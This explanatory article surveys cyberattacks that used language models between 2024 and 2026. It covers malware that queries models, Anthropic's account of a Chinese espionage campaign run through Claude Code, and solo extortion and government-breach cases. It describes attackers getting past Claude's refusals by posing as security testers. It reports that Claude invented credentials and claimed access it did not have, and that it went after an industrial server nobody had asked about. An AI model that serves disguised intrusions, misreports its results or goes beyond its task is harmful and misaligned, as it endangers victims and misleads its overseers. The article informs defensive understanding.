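# Cyberattacks carried out with current language models, and how they differ from earlier attacks

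## How intrusions work, and what language models did in them before late 2025

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to spy on, steal from or damage someone else's computer systems. Many cyberattacks are intrusions, a term that covers both unauthorised entry into a computer system or network and whatever the attacker does once inside. Until recently, people did nearly all of the thinking in an intrusion and used software to speed up particular tasks. Since September 2025, AI companies, security firms and governments have published detailed accounts of intrusions in which language models did much of that work. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text or computer code in reply to a written request (a prompt). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. This section explains what an intrusion consists of and what the models were already doing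 in earlier ones, so that the recent attacks can be compared with them.

### The stages of an intrusion

Pellworth Haulage, a fictional company with eighty employees, has a public website, an email system, a gateway through which staff log in from home, and a server that holds contracts and payroll records. An attacker wants the data on that server.

An intrusion starts with reconnaissance, which means learning about the target from outside. The attacker reads the company's website, finds out who runs the payroll, and works out which brand of gateway the company uses. Most of this is slow, ordinary reading.

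The next step is first access. The attacker can use phishing, which means deceiving someone with a message, such as an email to the payroll clerk that appears to come from the company's bank but leads to a false login page or carries malware (a malicious program). Phishing tailored to one person is called spear-phishing. The attacker can also log in with stolen credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a user's or program's right of access. Or the attacker can go through the gateway if it has a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses it.

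A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when an attacker first uses it, so Pellworth would have had no fix to install. An n-day is one that someone has already disclosed or patched, but that stays open on systems whose owners have not updated them. Finding a zero-day has usually taken expert research, while using an n-day takes a working exploit and a victim who is behind on updates.

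Suppose the clerk opened the attachment. The attacker now controls the laptop but has only the clerk's rights, which do not extend to the server. Gaining privileges means obtaining an administrator's rights, perhaps by exploiting a second vulnerability or finding a password that a technician once saved on the laptop. This overlaps with lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The attacker might move from the laptop to the mail system and from there to the server. A spy would then copy the files and try to stay unnoticed for months. A criminal may threaten to publish the files, or use ransomware to encrypt them and demand money for the key.

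Real intrusions rarely move straight from one stage to the next. The attacker tries something, reads the result and chooses the next step, often going back a stage. Software has automated individual steps for decades, but choosing the next one required a trained person, which limited how many companies one person could attack at once. A language model can carry out a single step, such as writing the bank's email, and leave every decision to the attacker, or it can make the decisions itself.

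### Three degrees of AI involvement

A model that makes decisions in an intrusion needs a way to act on them. An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. Ordinary software makes this possible by passing the goal to the model, running the command the model writes in reply, returning the output, and repeating the cycle. An agent framework is software that gives one or more models tools, memory and a division of labour, so one model might map Pellworth's network while another tests the gateway.

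AI involvement in an attack comes in three degrees. In an assisted attack, the model helps a person. For instance, an Iranian group called Storm-0817 used OpenAI's models to develop and debug "rudimentary" Android malware, as TechTarget reported when OpenAI published the case in October 2024. The group still had to get the malware onto phones itself.

In a semi-autonomous attack, the model carries out parts of the attack itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals software developers' credentials and then uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. No one directs that search while it runs, though people wrote the program and chose its purpose.

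An autonomous attack is one that the model runs without a person directing the steps. A probable example comes from October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a security researcher watched for a couple of weeks as a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) calls the hacker's AI agents autonomous and reports that researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000. A person still started the campaign and paid for it.

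Autonomy is easily confused with automation. Long before language models existed, worms spread through networks with nobody directing them, but they followed a fixed script. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on the difference between the two, grades hacking tools from 0 to 5 on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Tools at levels 4 and 5 cover the same tasks, from planning an attack to repairing the flaw, so the two levels presumably differ in how much a person still supervises. In June 2025 the paper listed no existing tool at level 5 and labelled that level "Aspirational".

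### Chatbots as assistants, 2024 to early 2025

The public record of language models being used in intrusions effectively starts in February 2024. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a catalogue of published reports, which the security writer Daniel Miessler presented in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). Its five entries for 2023 all concern faked voices or faces.

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models and announced that they had closed the groups' accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) give matching descriptions of what the groups wanted.

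| Group | State link | Uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts and think tanks; understanding published vulnerabilities; drafting phishing messages |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; help with code; ways for malware to escape detection |
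| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; reading up on intelligence agencies and other hacking groups; fixing code |

Most of this corresponds to the reconnaissance and the preparation of the first email in the attack on Pellworth. Crimson Sandstorm generated one message that claimed to be from an international development agency, and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group controlled. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine, and noted that the model refused to help when the group asked for code that looked malicious. A few of Charcoal Typhoon's requests were about the kind of commands an attacker needs after breaking in. But the groups still had to send the emails, break in, and move through the network themselves.

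Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. OpenAI thought the cases were consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4, which had found "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. Both companies had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and they could see what the groups typed better than what the groups did afterwards. But the details support the conclusion, because even these experienced intelligence services used the models in much the same way as any office might.

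The disclosures that followed in October 2024 mostly added new cases rather than new abilities. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected Chinese group that used the company's models to research vulnerabilities and write code while sending phishing emails to the company's staff. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) describes an Iran-linked group that researched industrial control systems and default credentials, the factory-set passwords on equipment.

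Language models made an early and lasting difference in phishing. Poor grammar and odd phrasing used to give many false emails away. Models remove those signs, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains, and they can also keep up a believable correspondence over several messages before the attacker sends any malware. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona the target might respond to. This saves attackers hours of work and lets them write in languages they don't know, but it doesn't help them move beyond the first computer they compromise.

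Malware written with models took longer to appear, and the evidence for it is more indirect. In September 2024, HP's security arm wrote that convincing AI-written lures had been around for some time but that there was little sign of AI-written malicious code in real attacks (HP Wolf Security, 2024). It described one exception from that spring, a campaign against French speakers that spread AsyncRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, through scripts very probably written with AI. HP based this judgment on the scripts' style, which included a comment explaining each line and names in the programmer's native language. Style is weaker evidence than a log of someone's requests to a model, since a tidy human programmer can write the same way. Even if the inference is right, AI was used to write only the scripts that delivered AsyncRAT, which already existed.

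A better-supported case is FunkSec, a strain of ransomware that several researchers think a language model partly wrote. Its developer compiled seven versions in the first six days of January 2025, according to *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 took that pace as a sign of AI help.

For the same study, Unit 42 gathered 405 malware samples with any connection to AI and searched for them on its customers' computers. It found 12. More than half of these were versions of FunkSec, and another was hidden in a supposed recipe app whose AI was more branding than function. The rest of the 405 were mostly research demonstrations, tests of security products and ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and its existing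 defences caught all 12. However, the searches covered only computers with the company's own product on them and stopped in June 2025, before the recent attacks. They are good evidence about that earlier period but provide none about the recent attacks.

### Malware that queries a model, 2025

Joyce (2025), the head of Google's threat intelligence, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that up to January 2025 attackers had used Gemini mostly to work faster. During 2025, attackers began using malware that sent requests to a language model while running on the victim's computer, and ran the code that came back. Ordinary malware carries its instructions inside it, and antivirus software can be updated to recognise them.

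The clearest case is LAMEHUG, a program that Ukraine's computer emergency team found in July 2025. According to SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state service to which the team belongs, the attackers used a compromised account to email government bodies, posing as a ministry official, with LAMEHUG in the attachment (*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, 2025). Once on a computer, the program sent written descriptions of what it needed to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model available through Hugging Face, a platform for openly released models. The model returned Windows commands, which LAMEHUG ran without any check. These commands gathered information about the machine and copied documents from the user's folders, which the program then sent to the attackers.

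SSSCIP linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian group that overlaps with the one Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Microsoft reported in early 2024 that Forest Blizzard had been asking a chatbot about radar and getting help with basic scripts. *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes the program as the first known malware to build a language model into its workflow. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks it as PROMPTSTEAL, had not seen such a program in live operations before.

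The model contributed little. Any administrator knows the commands for listing a computer's hardware and copying its documents, and the attackers could have written them into the program beforehand. People chose the victims, took over the email account, wrote the lure, decided what to collect and ran the servers that received it. The model did not receive the output of its commands, so it could not choose a next step. LAMEHUG is semi-autonomous only in the narrow sense that the model supplied a few commands for a plan people had already fixed.

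The design also has a drawback for the attacker. According to Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's *LABScon25 Replay*, much of this malware has to carry its prompts and a key to the model service inside its own file, where defenders can look for them. The two researchers, who work for the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of material on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files containing such keys. They then looked for malicious prompts and found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malware of this type. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*, MalTerminal must date from before late 2023, when the GPT-4 connection it relied on closed, and there is no evidence anyone ever deployed it. The idea is therefore nearly as old as GPT-4, but an attacker put it to use only in 2025.

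Much of the other AI-related malware was unfinished. PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code at intervals so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but its developer had left the rewriting function switched off, and the program could not break into anything. HONESTCUE, from September 2025, obtained part of its code from Gemini, and Google Threat Intelligence Group judged it to be an experiment by one person or a small group. Google's November 2025 list of AI-related malware marks three of the five families as seen in operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, only contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, so LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT are the only two on the list that used a language model in operations.

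The most capable example came from a university. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025). The program used a model running locally to write code for searching, stealing and encrypting files. ESET had not seen it in actual attacks, and in early September it added that academics had been in touch about a prototype that closely resembled the samples. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* confirms that researchers at the engineering school created PromptLock. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), reports that openly available models could sustain a ransomware attack in a closed loop without human involvement, from surveying the machine to composing a personalised extortion demand. So by the summer of 2025 the later stages of an intrusion could run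 autonomously in a laboratory. The paper's abstract does not list gaining access to the victim's machine among the models' tasks.

### What may have changed

Outside the laboratory, models had done little of the attacking themselves. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 attacks for 2024, and people carried out all of them with AI as an assistant. It lists 80 for 2025, and in 13 of those, including an extortion case from August, a model did some of the work itself. The accounts that began to appear that autumn describe agents carrying out several stages of an intrusion in a row.

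One explanation is that the models got better at hacking. GPT-4 added little in early 2024, but a later model may choose the next step well enough to replace the human operator. If so, attacks should grow more ambitious as new models come out, and controlled tests should show the same improvement.

But the software around the models changed too. An agent framework gives a model the results of its own commands, which LAMEHUG never did, and might get far more out of an equally capable model. Attackers can get such frameworks free. Miessler counts 154 open-source ones built for offensive use, and has found reports that 14 of them were used in real attacks, by 26 groups in total.

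The attackers may also differ in skill. A trained state team can get results with a mediocre model, and a novice may complete a first intrusion with help from a good one. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Judging uplift from a successful attack requires some idea of what that attacker could have done alone.

The record is also limited to attacks that somebody noticed and made public. AI companies can monitor requests to their own services, but not to a model that an attacker runs privately. Even on those services, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests that could equally be innocent, such as translating a text or modifying code. A company that monitors more closely will find more attacks, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

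Cases from September 2025 onwards may differ from these earlier ones because of changes in the models, the software around them, who uses them, or how closely people are looking.

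## The Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude Code, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, noticed someone using the model to break into organisations' networks. The main account is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November. The company labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, using Claude for most of the hands-on hacking.

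Unlike the model behind LAMEHUG, Claude received the results of each command and used them to choose the next, while people approved the major steps. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and outside researchers disputed parts of this account within days.

### The targets

GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name the targets. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), which quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, reports "as many as four" successful intrusions. The attackers took sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not got into any part of the US government, but would not comment on whether they had tried.

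*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) adds that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country. American officials use "critical infrastructure" for banks and chemical plants as well as power stations, so the term could describe sectors already on the original list.

Four out of 30 is about 13%. Most of the attempts failed, and Anthropic's report does not break down where they stopped.

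### What Claude did and what people decided

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run the code it writes. A person entered a target, and the framework had Claude divide the attack into tasks and pass these to other instances of Claude, each with a narrow job such as checking whether a password worked. The instances could use ordinary security software, including network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other programs. The framework tracked each attack's progress and used the results to set the next tasks. The operators posed as legitimate security testers to get Claude to cooperate.

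Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding a way in | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the break-in |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Approved the use of credentials, especially on sensitive systems |
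| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| Records | Documented every phase | Used the records to plan further work |

The report gives times for two worked examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, preparing an exploit, breaking in and looking around. A person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

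If Pellworth Haulage had been on the list, the attacker could have entered its name in the morning, read about a tested way through the gateway after lunch, and decided in a few minutes whether to use it. Meanwhile, the framework would have been working on other companies.

In its shorter post about the case, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that at these points someone would tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure about something that looked wrong.

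At least one of these checks came early in the attack. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude tested them for weaknesses. The check late in the attack looks weaker. In the database example, the person's review comes after Claude has created an extra account for getting back in and downloaded the results, so the operator seems to have been deciding what to keep more than whether to steal anything.

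Claude could continue an attack over several days, and its notes let a different operator take over. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

### How Anthropic found the campaign and ended it

In December 2025, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress how the company had responded. His testimony is in the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). One of Anthropic's automated systems for detecting suspicious use flagged the activity, and people then investigated. This happened within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm.

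Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to get through the large amount of data. If the two periods ran one after the other, the attackers could have kept some of their accounts for more than three weeks. When a congressman asked why detection had taken so long, Graham replied that the group had put a lot of resources into getting around the safeguards.

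Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude, but only the victims could remove them from networks they had already entered. Other teams may already have had access to those networks by then, and it is unclear from the public reports whether every victim managed to remove the attackers.

Anthropic says it has since improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse and begun building systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. It also shared technical traces of the campaign with other AI developers.

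### The link to China

Anthropic based its attribution partly on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups. The targets also matched what Klein would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. The operators worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks, stayed away at weekends and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence on their own, since several countries share China's time zone and an attacker can fake a schedule. Klein told CyberScoop that there was more evidence he could not disclose.

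China's Foreign Ministry replied that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Some outside researchers also found the story odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American service that was likely to catch them when they could run a model privately. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham's explanation was that the hackers used Claude because it was better than the models they had at home. This suited his argument to Congress for restricting chip exports to China, but it requires less guesswork about the attackers' motives than Saade's explanation.

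Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed the campaign to a "suspected state-sponsored" group. This sounds more cautious than "high confidence", but the report also uses the phrase for other groups, so it may not reflect new doubt.

### What the figure of 80 to 90% measures

The best-known figure from the case is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. Its full report gives the figure as a share of "all tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of the attack, and puts people's share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". In his written testimony, Graham described it as a share of the campaign's tasks and said that in the remaining tasks people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. When he spoke to the committee, he called it a share of the work that had previously required humans.

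If the two worked examples are typical, it can't be a share of time. In those examples, the person's part took 1 to 14% of the total time, or only 3 to 5% if the longer reviews were for the longer attacks.

Anthropic estimated the figure from the pace of the activity, the number of requests and their pattern. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The first version of Anthropic's shorter post gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) Nobody could have typed requests that fast, but a simple script could have sent them, so the speed alone doesn't show how much Claude was choosing for itself. Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote out, which is better evidence because a model sorting through stolen files would do that and one explaining things to a person wouldn't.

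The figure leaves out the work people did beforehand to build the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the whole system. It also leaves out anything the operators may have done without Claude, such as trying stolen passwords by hand, because Anthropic can only observe its own service.

A count of tasks also doesn't reflect how much each one mattered. Choosing to attack a particular ministry takes one line of typing, while mapping its network can take hundreds of requests, many of them just to run an ordinary scanner and read its output. Doing 85% of the tasks therefore doesn't mean supplying 85% of the skill. And since most of the attacks failed, much of Claude's work must have achieved nothing.

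Anthropic estimates that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Graham called this estimate preliminary and offered the 80 to 90% figure to illustrate it. The two are probably the same estimate in different forms, since one operator in a group of eleven is 9% of the staff.

By the definitions used here, the campaign was semi-autonomous. Individual stages ran for hours without anyone directing them, but the attack as a whole paused for human input. Klein described it as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The full headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) includes a similar label, "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

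### Claude's errors

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that it would also report that it had entered an internal system when it had not.

The attackers therefore couldn't rely on any result until someone had checked it, and Graham testified that this extra work made the operation less effective. According to Klein, these exaggerations made human review necessary. If so, some approval points existed because the model was unreliable, not only because the operators wanted to stay in charge. A more reliable model could run longer between reviews in the same framework.

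Some of these mistakes would have been quick to detect. A false password fails the first time anyone tries it, and Claude was already testing credentials. A false claim that a document is valuable takes longer to check, because a person who knows the subject has to read the document. Anthropic gives neither an error rate nor an estimate of the hours lost.

The review times in the worked examples are hard to reconcile with this. Ten minutes is very little time to check four hours of work by a model that often exaggerates. The operators may have skimmed, or Anthropic may have chosen sessions that went well. The operators may also have checked the work outside Claude, in which case people did more than the reported 10 to 20% of the work.

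### The dispute over the report

Most of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with such a report. These are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their network. Anthropic published none and did not answer a request for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

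The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that the paper left out which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk. The article adds that the security firm Volexity had included such details a month earlier in a report on a different group with suspected links to China. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up and which standard tools could have handled.

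Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with technology companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated this under oath. Private sharing can help those partners defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check the report.

Anthropic did publish indicators with its September 2026 report, which security experts largely applauded, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). But the cases in that report date from December 2025 onwards, so the indicators don't cover GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues later counted 30 attack techniques used by that group, across 13 of the 14 categories in MITRE's catalogue. Their count adds to the original report on the group, but it still doesn't give defenders anything they could search for.

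Critics also objected that the attack used ordinary tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic's original report also describes the attackers' software as overwhelmingly open source, and Graham listed the lack of new attack techniques among the campaign's limitations. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002's range of techniques resembled that of dozens of medium-risk users.

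They nevertheless gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, mainly because of how it had linked the techniques together. The score is Anthropic's own measure, and it also depends on who the attackers are and how much harm they could do.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compared the use of AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been around for decades without making attacks much more severe. The comparison works for the individual tools, because a company that can detect a scanner can also detect it when Claude runs it. But Metasploit does not read a map of an unfamiliar network and decide what to try next, which Anthropic considered the new part of the attack.

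Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. A low success rate may be acceptable when each attempt takes an operator little time. Nobody knows whether human attackers would have done better against the same 30 organisations, because there is no comparison.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic does have an interest, because it sells models to security teams and the report advises them to use AI. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released models openly.

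Motives of this kind are a reason to want outside evidence, but they don't show that the report is wrong. Parts of it are also unflattering to Anthropic. The attackers got past its safeguards, its model repeatedly produced false information, and most of the break-ins failed. Some independent evidence also supports the general picture. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2025, Volexity caught Chinese-backed hackers using language models to pick targets, write phishing emails and develop malware. This shows that such groups were using AI, but not that Claude carried out the intrusions described in the report.

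The doubts about autonomy are harder to settle. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked Ars Technica why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. He misreads the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude frequently got things wrong.

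But Tentler also asked whether a model could link so many steps together at all, and by then there was some evidence that it could. Raz and colleagues had run the later stages of a ransomware attack in a laboratory without human involvement. Earlier in 2025, an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the leaderboards at companies that pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop.

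In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by agent frameworks that anyone can download. This makes the 2025 account easier to believe, but it doesn't verify the exact percentage, and the information about GTG-1002 in these later reports also comes from Anthropic.

### What was new

Klein told CyberScoop that the misuse of Claude changed quickly during 2025. In March, attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot to make malware and phishing messages. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, Claude Code was carrying out GTG-1002's intrusions.

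In the 2024 cases, models only advised, and people had to carry out every step against the victim. GTG-1002's framework ran Claude's commands directly against the victims' systems. In an extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, a person directed the operation throughout.

The campaign also used Claude in stages of an intrusion where attackers seldom used a model. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement.

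The other change was that one person could manage more attacks, because an operator who only reads a summary every few hours can supervise many networks at once. A Chinese state group could presumably have broken into any of the four organisations without Claude, using the same free tools, but Anthropic estimates that running the whole campaign that way would have taken about ten people.

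## Lone operators and extortion groups, August 2025 to August 2026

A model that does a team's work should matter more to a criminal working alone, who usually can't hire a team, than to a state group like GTG-1002, which can. Since August 2025, Anthropic, Amazon and several security firms have described attackers who worked alone or in small groups and used models for much of the work. Their victims included healthcare providers, a tax authority, an airline and political organisations. It is harder to tell what the attackers could have done without AI, because some were clearly experienced and almost nothing is known about others.

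### Extortion with Claude Code

In August 2025, a few weeks before it noticed GTG-1002, Anthropic announced that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the attacker GTG-2002 and says the attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month. These included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker also took files from a defence contractor and a financial institution.

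GTG-2002 threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as a ransomware gang would. The ransom notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also writes that some demands exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether any victim paid.

Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways to find vulnerable ones, collected credentials, helped with lateral movement and disguised malware so that antivirus software would miss it. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted those figures and set deadlines of two or three days. It also drew up "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the data. Reading accounts and writing threatening letters take different skills from breaking into networks, and one person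 got help with all three from the same program.

The attacker also gave Claude a standing file of instructions with their preferred methods, a checklist for each new network and rules about which targets to put first. Anthropic described this person as a "sophisticated cybercriminal", which is better evidence of skill than the file, since a novice might have copied one. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The Verge, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, that one "sophisticated actor" could now do what used to take a team of them. GTG-2002 is therefore evidence that one skilled person can do the work of several, but it is little evidence of what novices can do.

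Klein also said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". This goes further than the written report, which describes Claude as supporting and guiding the operator during the live break-ins. The attack was semi-autonomous, since Claude ran commands and made some decisions while a person directed the operation.

The same August report describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have made the malware work without Claude. The buyers still had to get the ransomware into a victim's network themselves.

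### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In late December 2025, someone began using Claude to break into Mexican government systems. By mid-February 2026 they had got into at least nine public bodies, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found records of the operation, including long conversations with Claude, that the attacker had left publicly accessible online. The victims Gambit named include the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and the water utility in Monterrey (Claims Journal, 2026).

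Gambit had the logs, so it could count what Anthropic could only estimate for GTG-1002. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, which quotes Gambit's technical report, reports that the attacker's 1,088 prompts led the AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so the attacker was steering Claude fairly closely, whereas GTG-1002's operators could leave it alone for hours. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands in the operation.

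The attacker used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as an analyst. A script that Claude had written sent GPT-4.1 data from 305 servers, which it turned into 2,597 reports on how the servers worked. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told reporters that these reports included advice on which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use, but OpenAI said that its tools had refused to help. Both statements could be true if the model rejected requests that looked like hacking but agreed to summarise a server's settings, which is also a normal task for an IT department.

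Claude also refused at first. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) reports a delay of about 40 minutes. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the attacker had bypassed its safeguards, but said Claude still refused some later requests. Anthropic's confirmation and the recovered logs make this case better supported than GTG-1002, for which almost all the evidence comes from one company.

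The scale is less certain. Gambit reported 150 gigabytes of stolen data and 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the tax figure must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. If those records had filled all 150 gigabytes, they would have averaged less than 800 bytes each, with no room for the vehicle, property and civil records that Gambit also lists. So the attacker probably had access to much more data than they copied. Gambit's earlier post lists "295 civil records", presumably with a word missing, while Hackread reports 220 million for Mexico City alone.

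Some of the supposed victims denied being breached. The electoral institute reported no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. Gambit says the attacker controlled Jalisco's entire server system and could reach 37 database servers, some with health records and data on victims of domestic violence. The denials are weak evidence, because an agency that had missed an intrusion would also report finding none. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it made the case public.

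Nobody has identified the attacker. Gambit's earlier post describes "a small group of individuals", while its later report describes one person. The attacker combined manual techniques with AI and started by giving Claude more than a thousand lines of hacking instructions, which suggests some experience or at least access to someone else's. But they carelessly left the whole record in public. They seem to have had no fixed plan. Simpson said the attacker wanted government identities and kept asking Claude where else to find them.

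The roughly 400 scripts that Gambit recovered included 20 exploits for 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Claude had to adapt the exploits to each system but didn't have to discover the flaws. Gambit's researchers thought that ordinary measures, such as updating old software and dividing up the networks, could have stopped the attacker.

The attack on Monterrey's water utility was less successful. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that connects the office network to industrial equipment and recognised it as an important target, although nobody had asked it to look for one. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the server's login page.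 After two rounds failed, the attacker went to steal data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

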